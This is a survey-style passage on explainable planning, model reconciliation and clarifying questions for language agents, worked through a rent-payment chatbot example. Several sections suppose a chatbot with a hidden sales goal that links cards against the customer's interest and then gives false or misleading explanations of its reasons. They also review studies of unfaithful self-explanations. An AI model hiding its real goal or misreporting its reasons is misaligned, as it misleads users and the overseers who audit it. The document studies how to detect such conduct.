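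*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* does report results, for a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A user asks why the robot can't do something, and a language model finds the objects and the action in the question. It then compares them with the robot's records in a fixed order:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
2. Is the action in fact possible now?
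3. Has the robot detected this particular object in the room?
4. Is the action blocked, and by which unmet precondition? If the action isn't listed as blocked either, the robot has never learned it.

The first mismatch is used as the explanation. The user's question shows which belief is relevant. Someone who asks why the robot can't pour from the thermos evidently thinks it should be able to.

The researchers wrote 40 test conversations and ran each three times with Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters. The assistive-robotics system was right every time about undetected objects and 78.8% of the time about unmet preconditions. Many of its errors came from obscure names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on unmet preconditions to 92.4%. The same language model did considerably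 worse when it had only a camera image instead of the robot's records. The set of situations was small, one of the researchers and the language model itself graded the answers, and the researchers did not run a user study.

This approach explains why an action is impossible, but not why a plan is the best one. Suppose the customer asks, "Why can't you just use my card?" The system would answer that schedule-card-payment is blocked because no card is linked. The customer would then expect the chatbot to link the card straight away and be surprised again by the identity check. Finding both corrections at once requires comparing whole plans.

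The robot also accepts corrections. If it says the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the robot overwrites its record. This makes sense when the user can see the microwave. But a bank can't let a customer change "not verified" to "verified" by saying so. Its chatbot should look up the customer's status again instead.

### When the agent acts from a different model

In both systems, the language model interprets the user's side of the conversation, while the robot's own model remains explicit. This use of a language model should carry over to language agents fairly easily. The method's use of the agent's model is harder to transfer, because it assumes that this model produced the plan. Sreedharan and colleagues allow the agent's model to be wrong about the world, since an agent can explain only what it believes, but they don't consider an agent whose written model differs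 from whatever it acts on.

A chatbot with the sales goal S (rent paid, card linked) may take the same three steps as one protecting the money. A reconciliation program that uses the bank's written model and the stated goal will produce the same two corrections for both. Each correction is true of the bank, and together they show that the plan serves the customer's stated goal at the lowest cost. But they give a false account of why the sales chatbot linked a card. A bank could honestly present these corrections as a reason to accept the plan, but not as that chatbot's reason for choosing it.

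If the explanation cites a missing card, the bank can check this by repeating the request in a test system with a card already on file. If the chatbot still verifies the customer and links a card, it was not responding to the fact in the explanation. If it goes straight to the payment, the missing card did influence its choice, but its goal is still uncertain, since a chatbot with goal S would have no more cards to link either. To tell the goals apart, the bank still needs to run a test with a customer who has plenty of money in checking.

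Language agents also make plans that aren't optimal in any written model. If the chatbot raises the credit limit on its way to paying the rent, its plan has four steps. Even after all three corrections, the customer can see a plan with three, so no complete explanation exists. A program that reports this is more useful than one that gives a plausible explanation anyway, because the user learns that the written model and the stated goal don't account for what the agent did.

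The method gives true explanations only because it forbids corrections that contradict the agent's model. Without that rule, as Sreedharan and colleagues note, a planner could generate explanations that are false according to its own model. It would still search for corrections that make the plan look optimal. Suppose the customer has plenty of money in checking, but the chatbot links a card anyway to meet its sales goal. The chatbot could truthfully explain that its goal includes linking a card, or falsely claim that the bank doesn't accept rent payments from checking accounts. Either correction makes the card route optimal in the customer's model, so neither the optimality test nor a preference for short explanations favours the true one.

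A language agent that writes its own explanations does not have to follow that rule. A separate program can check the agent's claims about the bank against the bank's records and would catch the false one here, but it has no record of the agent's goal. It can still check whether the stated goal supports the plan. With enough money in checking, the card route costs 3 when another route would cost 1, so the bank should investigate the chatbot before trying to explain the plan to the customer.

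## Finding the goals a user left unstated

The chatbot needed to find out what else the customer wanted before it emptied the checking account to pay the rent, because explaining the payment afterward wouldn't restore the money.

### Why users leave goals out

Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal G misaligned with the intended goal G* if, in the agent's model, some plan achieves every fact in G but not every fact in G*. In the rent example, pay-from-checking is such a plan if the customer wants to keep the funds but didn't say so.

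The customer's omission can be reasonable. Suppose the customer thinks that a card is already linked and that the chatbot can't use the checking account. In the customer's model, the only way to pay the rent is schedule-card-payment, which leaves the funds alone, so the customer has no reason to ask the chatbot to preserve them.

For the same reason, "Is that all you want?" is a poor question. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of someone who asks a robot for tea. This person would never think to specify that the tea should contain water, but if asked, could easily say whether they would mind tea made without it. Their method therefore asks about particular facts, and most of it is devoted to choosing which ones.

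*BASIS* (2026) tests language models on requests that stem from a user's false belief. For example, a user sees an error about a missing software module and asks for help based on a mistaken idea of the cause. To help, the model has to recognise the mistake and switch to the correct software environment.

### Choosing questions from the expected plan

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm needs the agent's model, the user's model and the plan the user expects. An agent could get this plan by asking the user how they expect it to do the task.

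1. Execute the expected plan in the user's model and record the final state, E. The intended goal must include the stated goal and can't include anything outside E.
2. If the agent can't achieve the stated goal at all, report this and stop.
3. If the agent can reach a state that contains all of E, follow that plan without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, ask whether the user cares about each remaining fact in E, starting with the most useful question.
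5. Stop with no plan if the agent can't achieve the stated goal together with the facts the user has confirmed. Stop with a plan as soon as one achieves the stated goal, the confirmed facts and every fact not yet asked about.

In the rent example, the customer's expected plan ends in {rent-paid, funds-in-checking, card-linked}. The stated goal covers one of these facts, so there are four possible intended goals.

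| Intended goal | Lowest cost at the bank | Does pay-from-checking alone achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| rent-paid | 1 | yes |
| rent-paid, funds-in-checking | 3 | no |
| rent-paid, card-linked | 3 | no |
| all three facts | 3 | no |

Two yes-or-no questions, one about the funds and one about the card, would identify the customer's goal. The algorithm skips both because the three-step card route achieves all three facts and is therefore acceptable under all four goals. The only drawback is that a customer who just wanted the rent paid gets two unnecessary steps.

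The agent needs to ask questions when it can't deliver everything the user expects. Suppose the bank has stopped accepting cards for rent. The chatbot can still pay the rent and link a card, but it can't pay the rent and keep the funds. It only needs to ask whether the customer wants to keep the funds. If so, no plan can meet all the customer's goals, and if not, the chatbot can achieve the rest. If it asked about the card instead, it still wouldn't know whether the customer wants to keep the funds.

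The algorithm estimates this usefulness with

V(f) = p(f) · V(yes) + (1 − p(f)) · V(no),

where p(f) is the probability that fact f belongs to the intended goal, and V(yes) and V(no) are rough lower bounds on how certain the agent would be, after each answer, about whether it can achieve that goal. The probability comes from goal recognition, applied to the user's proposed plan:

p(f) ∝ exp(−β|C(π) − C(π_f)|).

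Here C(π) is the cost of the expected plan, and C(π_f) is the lowest cost, in the user's model, of achieving the stated goal together with f. A fact therefore gets a higher probability if it explains why the user's plan is longer than the stated goal requires. In the rent example, both costs are 1 for either fact, so the two facts are equally likely. If each has a probability of one half, the question about the funds has a value of 1 and the question about the card a value of one half.

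If the customer doesn't mind losing the funds, the algorithm stops asking and treats the card as something the customer wants. The chatbot then verifies the customer, links a card and pays from checking, even though the customer may not need the card.

The card route also has the side effect of making verified true, which the customer didn't expect and may not want. Mechergui and Sreedharan handle this by adding opposite facts to the model, such as not-verified. The customer expects not-verified to be true in the final state, but the card route makes it false, so the chatbot can no longer skip the questions and may have to ask whether the customer minds an identity check.

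### How many questions it takes

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one fact from each goal and created the user's model by deleting random preconditions and delete effects. In 13 problems the algorithm needed no questions. In the other 12, it asked about between 28% and 95% of the eligible facts. One Rover problem took an average of 29 questions to find the missing fact.

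The tea example also shows that the estimate of usefulness is rough. The user proposes that the robot climb a ladder to fetch good tea leaves, but the robot can't climb. Asking whether using the ladder matters would be enough, yet the algorithm averaged 4.2 questions over ten runs and once asked eight. A program answered the questions, so these tests don't show whether people would answer correctly or put up with so many.

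The algorithm also assumes that the agent knows the user's model. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, instead give the agent a set of models the user might have. They look for bottleneck states, which every route to the goal must pass through, much like landmarks. In their example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to an art museum and assumes it will cross the river and pass through the city centre, but the metro route might do neither. The agent collects the bottlenecks from all the possible user models and asks the tourist about them until it has a plan that covers everything the tourist might still want, or knows that none exists.

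The expected cost of asking about a state is the cost of that question plus the cost of the questions likely to follow each answer. Tulli and colleagues prove that the best strategy starts with the states the agent can't reach, for the same reason that the question about the funds comes first above. In tests that again involved no people, this strategy took an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions on 4×4 grids, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about everything. On 8×8 grids, it took about 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 in three of the four environments.

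### Language models looking for hidden goals

Sikes and Sreedharan gave the same kind of problem to language models. They generated 500 problems, 100 in each of five planning domains. Each goal had two to six facts, and the researchers hid at least one of them from the robot. They also gave the human two to four false beliefs about the initial state. Each language model received both problem files, the shared domain file and the human's plan, which worked only in the human's model. It had to name every fact in the human's goal.

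No model asked a question unprompted, but the prompt told the models to give a final answer, so this is weak evidence about what they would do in a conversation. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave each model 100 sessions of incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

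In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to write questions, and another model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, played the human and answered them. The table compares results with and without these answers, using the same wording for the final request. A final answer is exact if it names every hidden fact and adds no wrong ones.

| Domain | Gemma: hidden facts found, before → after | Gemma: exact answers | Qwen: hidden facts found, before → after | Qwen: exact answers |
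|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 33% → 66% | 18% → 55% | 44% → 47% | 27% → 35% |
| Childsnack | 49% → 55% | 24% → 32% | 52% → 48% | 25% → 22% |
| Driverlog | 37% → 52% | 32% → 42% | 66% → 57% | 45% → 45% |
| Rovers | 48% → 60% | 29% → 39% | 75% → 70% | 56% → 52% |
| Satellite | 30% → 37% | 8% → 9% | 55% → 51% | 15% → 16% |

Even in its best domain, Qwen3.5-27B found 75% of the hidden facts but got only 56% of the problems exactly right. Asking questions helped Gemma-4-26B in every domain, most of all in Blocksworld, but Qwen found fewer hidden facts in four of the five domains when it asked. The share of answers that added wrong facts also rose after the models received replies, from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. Many runs never finished, including about a third of those in Rovers, so the percentages cover only completed problems.

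Some of these changes come from the simulated human rather than the questions. DeepSeek, which played the human, saw the full list of goals and often repeated it, so Qwen had nothing to work out. At other times DeepSeek gave false information, for example that the goals in the problem file were complete. It saw neither the human's plan nor the two planning models, although most of Qwen's questions were about how the plan related to the goals. A real user would know the plan, but would be less likely to answer with a list of formal facts.

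Sikes and Sreedharan did not run the planning algorithm on these problems. Its first step executes the human's plan in the human's model, which gives a list of all the facts that could be part of the goal. This would have helped with the wrong additions, because a program can reject any guess that isn't on the list.

### Unstated requirements in ordinary agent work

Whether an agent asks for missing information depends partly on whether the gap impedes its work. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different parts of the instructions from 48 computer tasks. They ran five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs. They counted a run as successful only if the agent finished the intended task and obeyed the original constraints, including any it had not been told about.

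| Missing from the instructions | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Successful | Estimated gain from the agents' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| the goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| context, such as which file to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

When constraints are missing, an agent finishes as often as usual and rarely notices the gap, whereas an unclear goal keeps it from finishing and gives it a reason to ask. The rent example is a case of missing constraints, because nothing in "pay the rent" shows the chatbot that the instruction is incomplete.

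The last column assumes that every agent that asked a question would have performed as well as it did with full instructions. It doesn't estimate what agents would gain by asking more often. The zero in the bottom row is also a harsh measure of judgement, since an agent can hardly be expected to obey a rule it had no way to discover.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes tests in which the agent could discover the unstated requirements by exploring its environment. In one of the 205 scenarios, a user wants to share a colleague's earphones, one each, to listen to a podcast. Besides connecting them, the agent has to combine the left and right channels and correct a volume balance that favours one ear. Other scenarios involve deleting files that may have no backup, or forwarding emails that contain private comments.

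The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. It met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average, so many of its failures were partial. In a sample of partial failures, agents often acted without checking their surroundings, turned on a main feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed something without considering whether the change should be temporary. Newer models may do better. The test also included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so the pass rate doesn't show how often agents fail in everyday use. The agents couldn't ask the user questions, so they had to guess when checking their surroundings didn't show what the user wanted.

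### Inferring the goal from words and actions

People often give incomplete instructions because their behaviour makes the meaning clear. A customer who says "pay the rent" just after opening the page for linking a card probably expects to use the card. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that infers a user's goal from both their instructions and their actions.

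CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan and mentions only part of it. For each candidate goal, a planner computes joint plans, and a language model estimates how likely the person would be to summarize each plan in those words. Bayesian inverse planning then combines these estimates with the likelihood of the person's actions. In a grid world with locked doors, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. The average was 0.55 from words alone, 0.31 from actions alone and 0.67 for human participants. GPT-4V, a language model of the time that could read images, averaged 0.29.

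CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

a* = argminₐ Σ P(g) Q(s, a, g), summed over all candidate goals g.

When someone asks CLIPS to open "the red door" and there are two, it opens the one that leads to more of the gems the person might want. In the rent example, this rule would make an agent very cautious. Paying from checking has an infinite cost if the funds must stay there, so any nonzero probability of that goal rules the action out. CLIPS can't ask questions, a feature Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left to later work. It also needs both a planning model and a list of goals.

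*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents GOOD, a system in which a language model proposes sets of goals in ordinary language as a conversation goes on. For example, "buy cake ingredients" might become "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12" and "don't buy dairy". In one version, the language model then compares goal sets in pairs and picks the one that fits the conversation better. The system acts on a goal set once its estimated win rate in these comparisons is above 85% and the estimate is certain enough. Until then, it can continue the conversation.

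In a simulated household, GPT-4.1-mini scored an average of 66.4% with GOOD, compared with 31.5% when it was given the whole conversation and left to act. The gain in a grocery shop was smaller, from 75.5% to 80.4%. Human raters also preferred GOOD's results, but a household run took 14 minutes instead of four. In these tests, a language model with a written profile simulated the users. The win rate measures how often the language model favours a goal over others it has proposed, not the probability that the goal is right, and the comparison excludes any requirement the model never proposes.

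### Asking or acting

A question has a cost, because the user has to stop and answer it. Let q be the probability that the customer wants the funds kept, L the loss if the chatbot spends them against the customer's wishes, and c the cost of a question, all measured on the scale where one action costs 1. The expected costs are

- paying from checking: 1 + qL
- paying by card: 3
- asking, then taking the cheaper acceptable route: c + 1 + 2q.

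| q | L | Pay from checking | Pay by card | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1.2 + c |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 + c |
| 0.1 | 100 | 11 | 3 | 1.2 + c |

With a potential loss of 100, paying from checking is a bad choice even if only one customer in ten would object. But the question is still worth at most 1.8, because paying by card avoids the loss at a cost of 3. A safe plan limits what a question is worth, however serious a wrong guess would be. If the bank stops accepting cards for rent, this limit disappears and the question is worth much more.

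The planning methods described above don't make this trade-off. Tulli and colleagues penalize questions so heavily that a more efficient plan can never justify one, and Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm likewise takes a longer plan that needs no questions. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) sets the opposite standard by requiring an agent to look or ask, however small the chance of a conflict. Looking is often easier than asking. If the chatbot checks the balance and finds plenty of money, it may not need to ask about emptying the account.

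An agent can also ask too late. In the sessions of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that included a question, GPT-5.2 first asked after an average of 43% of its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 50%. By then the chatbot in the rent example could already have spent the money. With a planning model, the bank can see in advance that pay-from-checking deletes a fact that no action restores, and require the chatbot to ask any question about the funds first.

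### What the explicit model adds

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports experiments in which language models told to ask when a request is unclear either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also describes a tendency towards safe, generic questions. In both papers, the remedy is to reward questions that reduce uncertainty, which doesn't require a planning model.

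With two explicit models, an agent can also work out which answers would change its plan. It can then ask, "The bank no longer takes cards for rent, so this payment would use up your checking account. Is that all right?", which gives the customer the one fact the decision depends on. A general question such as "Do you have any other preferences?" may only prompt the customer to repeat the stated goal. The agent can also use the model to tell when further questions are pointless and when the customer's wishes can't all be met.

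These benefits depend on facts that somebody has put in the model. In Sikes and Sreedharan's original story, the customer also expected the payment to go out at the end of the month. The model in the rent example has no dates, so the algorithm would find that the card route meets every expectation, ask nothing, and possibly pay on the wrong day. A language model might well ask about the date, because people often care when a payment leaves their account.

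## Answering why a plan was chosen over another

A user who shares the agent's picture of the task can still have questions about a plan, because working out its consequences takes effort. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* showed 15 people plans for three tasks and collected 168 questions about them. Seventy-five asked why the plan included a certain action, 35 asked why it used one action rather than another at a certain point, and 17 asked why it left an action out. Another 24 were about order or timing.

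*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) adds the question of why something can't be done at all. It also warns against true but empty answers, such as "because it got me closer to the goal". People ask for an explanation because they think the system knows something they don't.

In the example below, the customer wants the rent paid and the funds kept. The chatbot proposes to verify the customer, link a card and schedule a card payment.

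### Why this step?

An action usually belongs in a plan because a later action needs one of its effects. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) defines this relation, a causal link, as a triple of a producing action, a fact and a consuming action. The chatbot's plan contains three links, if the goal also counts as a consumer:

- ⟨verify-identity, verified, link-card⟩
- ⟨link-card, card-linked, schedule-card-payment⟩
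- ⟨schedule-card-payment, rent-paid, goal⟩

To answer "Why verify my identity?", a program follows the links from verify-identity to the goal. The bank links cards only for verified customers, and the customer needs a linked card to pay the rent. The customer might have seen that unaided in such a short plan. Fox and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure during peak demand that evening.

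Causal links also show whether an unexpected change during execution matters. If the card expires before the payment, the second link breaks and the chatbot has to replan. If the bank changes the customer's credit limit, no link breaks and the plan still works.

However, a causal link shows what a step contributes, not whether the plan needs it. If the customer wanted only to get the rent paid, all three links would still be intact, although a single payment from checking would be enough. Links reveal that a step is unnecessary only when it contributes nothing. For example, if the chatbot also raised the credit limit, no link would lead from that to the goal. Judging whether a useful step was worth taking requires looking at the alternatives.

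### Why not the other way?

A planner can answer a customer's question "Why not pay from checking?" by solving the task again with that payment required. The program in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* turns the question into a constraint. To force an action, it makes the action add a marker fact and includes that fact in the goal. To forbid an action, it adds a fact that is true at the start, makes the action delete it, and requires it to be true at the end. The planner solves the changed task, the plan validator VAL checks the new plan against the original model, and the user sees both plans side by side.

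When forced to include pay-from-checking, the planner finds no plan, because the payment removes the funds and no action restores them. "No plan exists" is a poor answer by itself, so the program can drop parts of the goal until it finds a plan. Without the requirement to keep the funds, paying from checking takes one step instead of three. The program can then tell the customer that the shorter plan empties the account.

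The comparison can also reveal a preference the customer never stated. Suppose the goal is only to pay the rent, the chatbot proposes paying from checking, and the customer asks, "Why not use my card?" The forced plan takes three steps instead of one but leaves the money in the account. The customer may prefer the longer plan after seeing this.

A forced action can be pointless, though. If the customer instead asks why the plan doesn't link a card, the planner may return verify-identity, link-card, pay-from-checking. This plan has the same cost as the card route and includes the suggested action, but it never uses the card. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't rule out such answers. Fox and colleagues note a related problem. When a program inserts the user's action and replans from there, the planner may undo the action and return to its original plan.

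In tests with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 benchmark problems, the median increase in planning time was below four seconds for every problem. The planner found no answer to 86 questions within the time limit, usually three minutes. On the harder problems, many of the constraints led to better plans than the original, and in those cases the answer to "Why not B?" is that the planner had missed it.

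### Why is this impossible?

Suppose the customer wants the rent paid and the funds kept, but refuses an identity check. No plan satisfies all three requirements. A planner can show this by searching every reachable state, but Fox and colleagues point out that an exhaustive search is hard to turn into a short argument.

A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of requirements that no plan can satisfy together, although some plan satisfies the rest whenever any one of them is dropped. The customer's three requirements form such a set:

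| Requirements kept | A plan that meets them |
|---|---|
| rent paid, funds kept | pay by card after an identity check |
| rent paid, no identity check | pay from checking |
| funds kept, no identity check | do nothing |
| all three | none |

A minimal correction set is a set of requirements whose removal makes the task solvable, with none removed unnecessarily. This task has three, each containing one requirement. If the customer also wants a higher credit limit, a second conflict appears, because raising the limit needs an identity check. Every correction set must now include at least one requirement from each conflict. The customer can accept the identity check, which resolves both conflicts, or give up the higher limit together with either the rent payment or the funds.

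A limited budget can also make goals conflict. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) covers tasks with hard goals that the plan must achieve, soft goals that it may leave out, and an upper bound on cost. If the chatbot could take only two steps, paying the rent and keeping the funds would conflict even with an identity check, because the card route takes three steps.

*RADAR-X* (2020) looks for conflicts among the actions a user proposes by testing subsets of them. It can also show the largest subsets that fit into a valid plan. If the customer asks for a plan that links a card and pays from checking while keeping the funds, RADAR-X would retain link-card and reject the payment. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of proposed actions.

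### Letting people ask in their own words

Few customers would phrase a question as a constraint or understand a list of conflict sets. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) therefore put a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, between the user and the program that computes the conflicts and corrections. The model suggests questions, translates the user's question into one of six formal types, translates any new goal into logic, and puts the formal answer into ordinary language. The system also tells users how it interpreted their question, so they can spot a mistranslation.

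Suppose the chatbot's current plan pays the rent from checking without an identity check, and the customer asks, "Can't you leave my money where it is?" The translator would turn this into the question of whether funds-in-checking can be satisfied. The explainer would look for conflicts between that fact and what the plan already achieves, and find the set of three above. The last language model might then write, "Not if you also want the rent paid without an identity check." If the customer asked how to keep the money, the explainer would use the correction sets to suggest dropping either of the other two requirements.

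In the user study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon. They chose from 19 activities, each worth one to three points, with 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets among them. They had 15 minutes to find a feasible set with as many points as possible, and higher scores earned larger bonuses. Neither the planner nor the language models had access to the points. One group could type questions or click on suggested ones, while the other chose from fixed questions and received answers from templates.

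| | Language-model interface (66 people) | Template interface (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but people with the language-model interface rated the explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. They asked half as many questions as the template group, but one question could cover many goals, and their questions required an average of 41.7 queries to the explainer. Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), which was not true of the template group. More motivated participants may have both asked more questions and planned better.

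Fouilhé and colleagues did not test the riskiest part of the design. The system identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91 of 100 sampled questions, but the researchers did not measure whether the final wording matched the formal answer. They also switched off the translation of new goals so that everyone had the same task. If a language model left out one member of a conflict set, it would give a false explanation of a correct result. A bank could reduce this risk by displaying the set beside the text.

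*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) divides the work similarly. A formal knowledge base supplies the content of a robot's explanations, and a language model makes them shorter and more readable. No user study has evaluated this system.

### Plans with continuous quantities

The rent example has only true-or-false facts, but a real account has a balance and a payment has a date. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* also covers tasks with numbers and times. In its warehouse example, a robot prepares a shelf long before the pallet arrives, and the user asks why it doesn't wait at least eight minutes. When the plan is forced to include that wait, the robot is in the way when its partner brings the pallet, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later.

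In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) studies tasks that combine discrete actions with quantities that change continuously, such as a water level or the speed of a car. The same method of changing the model and planning again works for questions about timing, the number of times an action occurs or the length of the plan. It is harder to show that no plan exists, because no algorithm can decide this for every such task. When a planner fails to find a plan, the user can't tell whether one exists. Sarwar therefore uses bounded reachability analysis, which checks whether the goal is reachable within a limited number of steps, so a negative result doesn't rule out longer plans.

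Sarwar explains why a particular route fails by looking for an irreducible infeasible set, the numerical counterpart of a minimal unsolvable subset. Suppose the account holds $1,200, the rent is $1,000 and the customer wants at least $500 left afterward. These three constraints can't all hold, but any two can. A fourth constraint, that the payment must go out by the fifth of the month, doesn't contribute to the conflict, so Sarwar leaves it out of the explanation.

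*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) instead breaks an impossible task into waypoints, regions that every successful run would have to pass through. If a robot can't reach a doorway on the only route to its goal, saying that it can't reach the doorway explains the failure better than saying that it can't reach the distant goal.

### What an agent says about its own reasons

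A language agent can answer all these questions without a planner. If asked why it verified the customer, the chatbot might say that the bank requires an identity check before any rent payment. A program could refute this plausible answer by checking the planning model, where pay-from-checking has no such precondition. Even if the claim about the bank were true, it might not be why the chatbot verified the customer.

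*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt a language model's explanation of its own decision. Language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs, asking for an explanation can change the decision, and a model may give a coherent but misleading rationale, for example to please the user. Reasoning written before the action avoids some of these problems, but it can also justify a choice already made. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) asks whether a model generates its action through its reasoning or alongside it.

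*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four common tests of whether an action depends on the stated reasoning. Suppose the chatbot writes that no card is linked, so it must verify the customer first. A tester can ask for the action before the chatbot has reasoned, change the text to say that a card is already linked, reword the text, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the chatbot verifies the customer every time, the action probably didn't depend on the stated reason. The result is hardest to interpret when the text has been changed to say a card is linked, since a careful agent might notice the error and ignore it.

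Results vary by model and task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested individual reasoning steps in 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In o4-mini, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. The tasks included school mathematics and judging the sentiment of a sentence. Strong models can often do these without written reasoning, so an unnecessary step may not be a false account of how the model reached its answer.

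An agent's written reasoning can strongly influence its choice of action. Okcu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B the prompt from one grid-world decision and part of the reasoning from another. The model assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that belonged with the borrowed reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the action it had originally chosen for the prompt it was given. When its eventual choice had a probability below 70%, adding one sentence in favour of its second choice always changed its preferred action. At 95% or above, the added sentence still did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases. Mouseli and Moayedi's file-handling agents also followed reasoning written for a different history.

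But reasoning can steer an action without explaining it well. The borrowed reasoning described another situation, and the model followed it anyway. Reasoning can also leave out what produced it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Similarly, a chatbot with a sales goal could write true sentences about card payments and act on them without ever mentioning the goal that led it to consider cards.

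A stated reason also does not show that the agent had evidence for it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software and found that agents may keep acting when testers withhold the decisive evidence. A requester's conflicting claim affected the agents more than missing evidence did.

Self-explanations are still informative on average. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models predicted another model's behaviour more accurately when they could read its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An auditor can therefore use an agent's explanation to decide what to test, but shouldn't accept it as proof in any single case.

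### Justifying a plan and explaining its origin

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, note that, given a model of the task, one can evaluate a plan without knowing how it was found. The formal methods can therefore be applied to a language agent's plans. If a planner, a chatbot and a bank clerk each proposed the card route, the causal links, the comparison with paying from checking and the conflict set would be the same.

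For the same reason, these answers don't show how the chatbot arrived at its plan. If a planner worked from the model, the link from verify-identity to link-card helps explain its choice, because an optimal planner would drop the identity check if the precondition were removed. A chatbot that never used the model might keep verifying customers anyway. As with an explanation that cites a missing card, the bank can test for this by removing the requirement in a test system, telling the chatbot, and checking whether it still verifies the customer.

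A justification is enough when someone is deciding whether to accept a particular plan, the model includes every consequence that matters to them, and the agent will carry out the plan as approved. A customer who wants the rent paid and the money left alone can then approve the card route, regardless of why the chatbot proposed it. The bank needs more than a justification if it wants to predict what the chatbot will do for the next customer, let it change plans along the way, or find out whether it is trying to sell cards.

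## Combining language models with planners and plan checkers

Causal links and conflict sets describe the bank's planning model, but a chatbot that never consults that model may act for other reasons. Hybrid systems address this by having a planner compute the plan from the planning model, or by having a program check the agent's plans or individual calls against it and block those that fail. The language model still interprets requests, proposes actions and talks to the customer.

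### The language model writes the task and a planner solves it

The simplest design is the pipeline that Liu, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *LLM+P* (2023).

1. An expert writes the domain file once and supplies one worked example, a request in ordinary language together with its task file.
2. The language model translates each new request into a task file.
3. A classical planner solves the task.
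4. The language model puts the plan into ordinary language, or a robot carries it out.

In the rent example, the language model only has to write the initial state and the goal. Suppose the customer says, "Pay the rent, but leave my checking account alone." If the translation drops funds-in-checking from the goal, the planner returns pay-from-checking, which is an optimal solution to the wrong task.

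These few lines are easy to audit. To get a plan that links the card, a chatbot with the sales goal S (rent paid, card linked) would have to add card-linked to the goal, or omit funds-in-checking from the initial state so that the card looks like the only way to pay the rent. A reviewer would notice the extra goal, and a check against the bank's records would reveal the missing fact.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven robot-planning domains and gave the planner 200 seconds per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a valid plan and, in brackets, the percentage with an optimal one.

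| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0 (0) | 100 (20) |
| Blocksworld | 30 (15) | 90 (90) |
| Floortile | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Grippers | 50 (35) | 100 (95) |
| Storage | 25 (0) | 85 (85) |
| Termes | 0 (0) | 20 (20) |
| Tyreworld | 15 (15) | 90 (10) |

Most of the pipeline's failures came from faulty task files, such as ones missing a fact from the initial state. In Floortile, GPT-4 left the tiles unconnected, so the robots could not move. Without the worked example, the pipeline solved no tasks in any domain. It also depends on the expert's domain file. If a language model writes that file too, errors reappear, such as the missing precondition of link-card.

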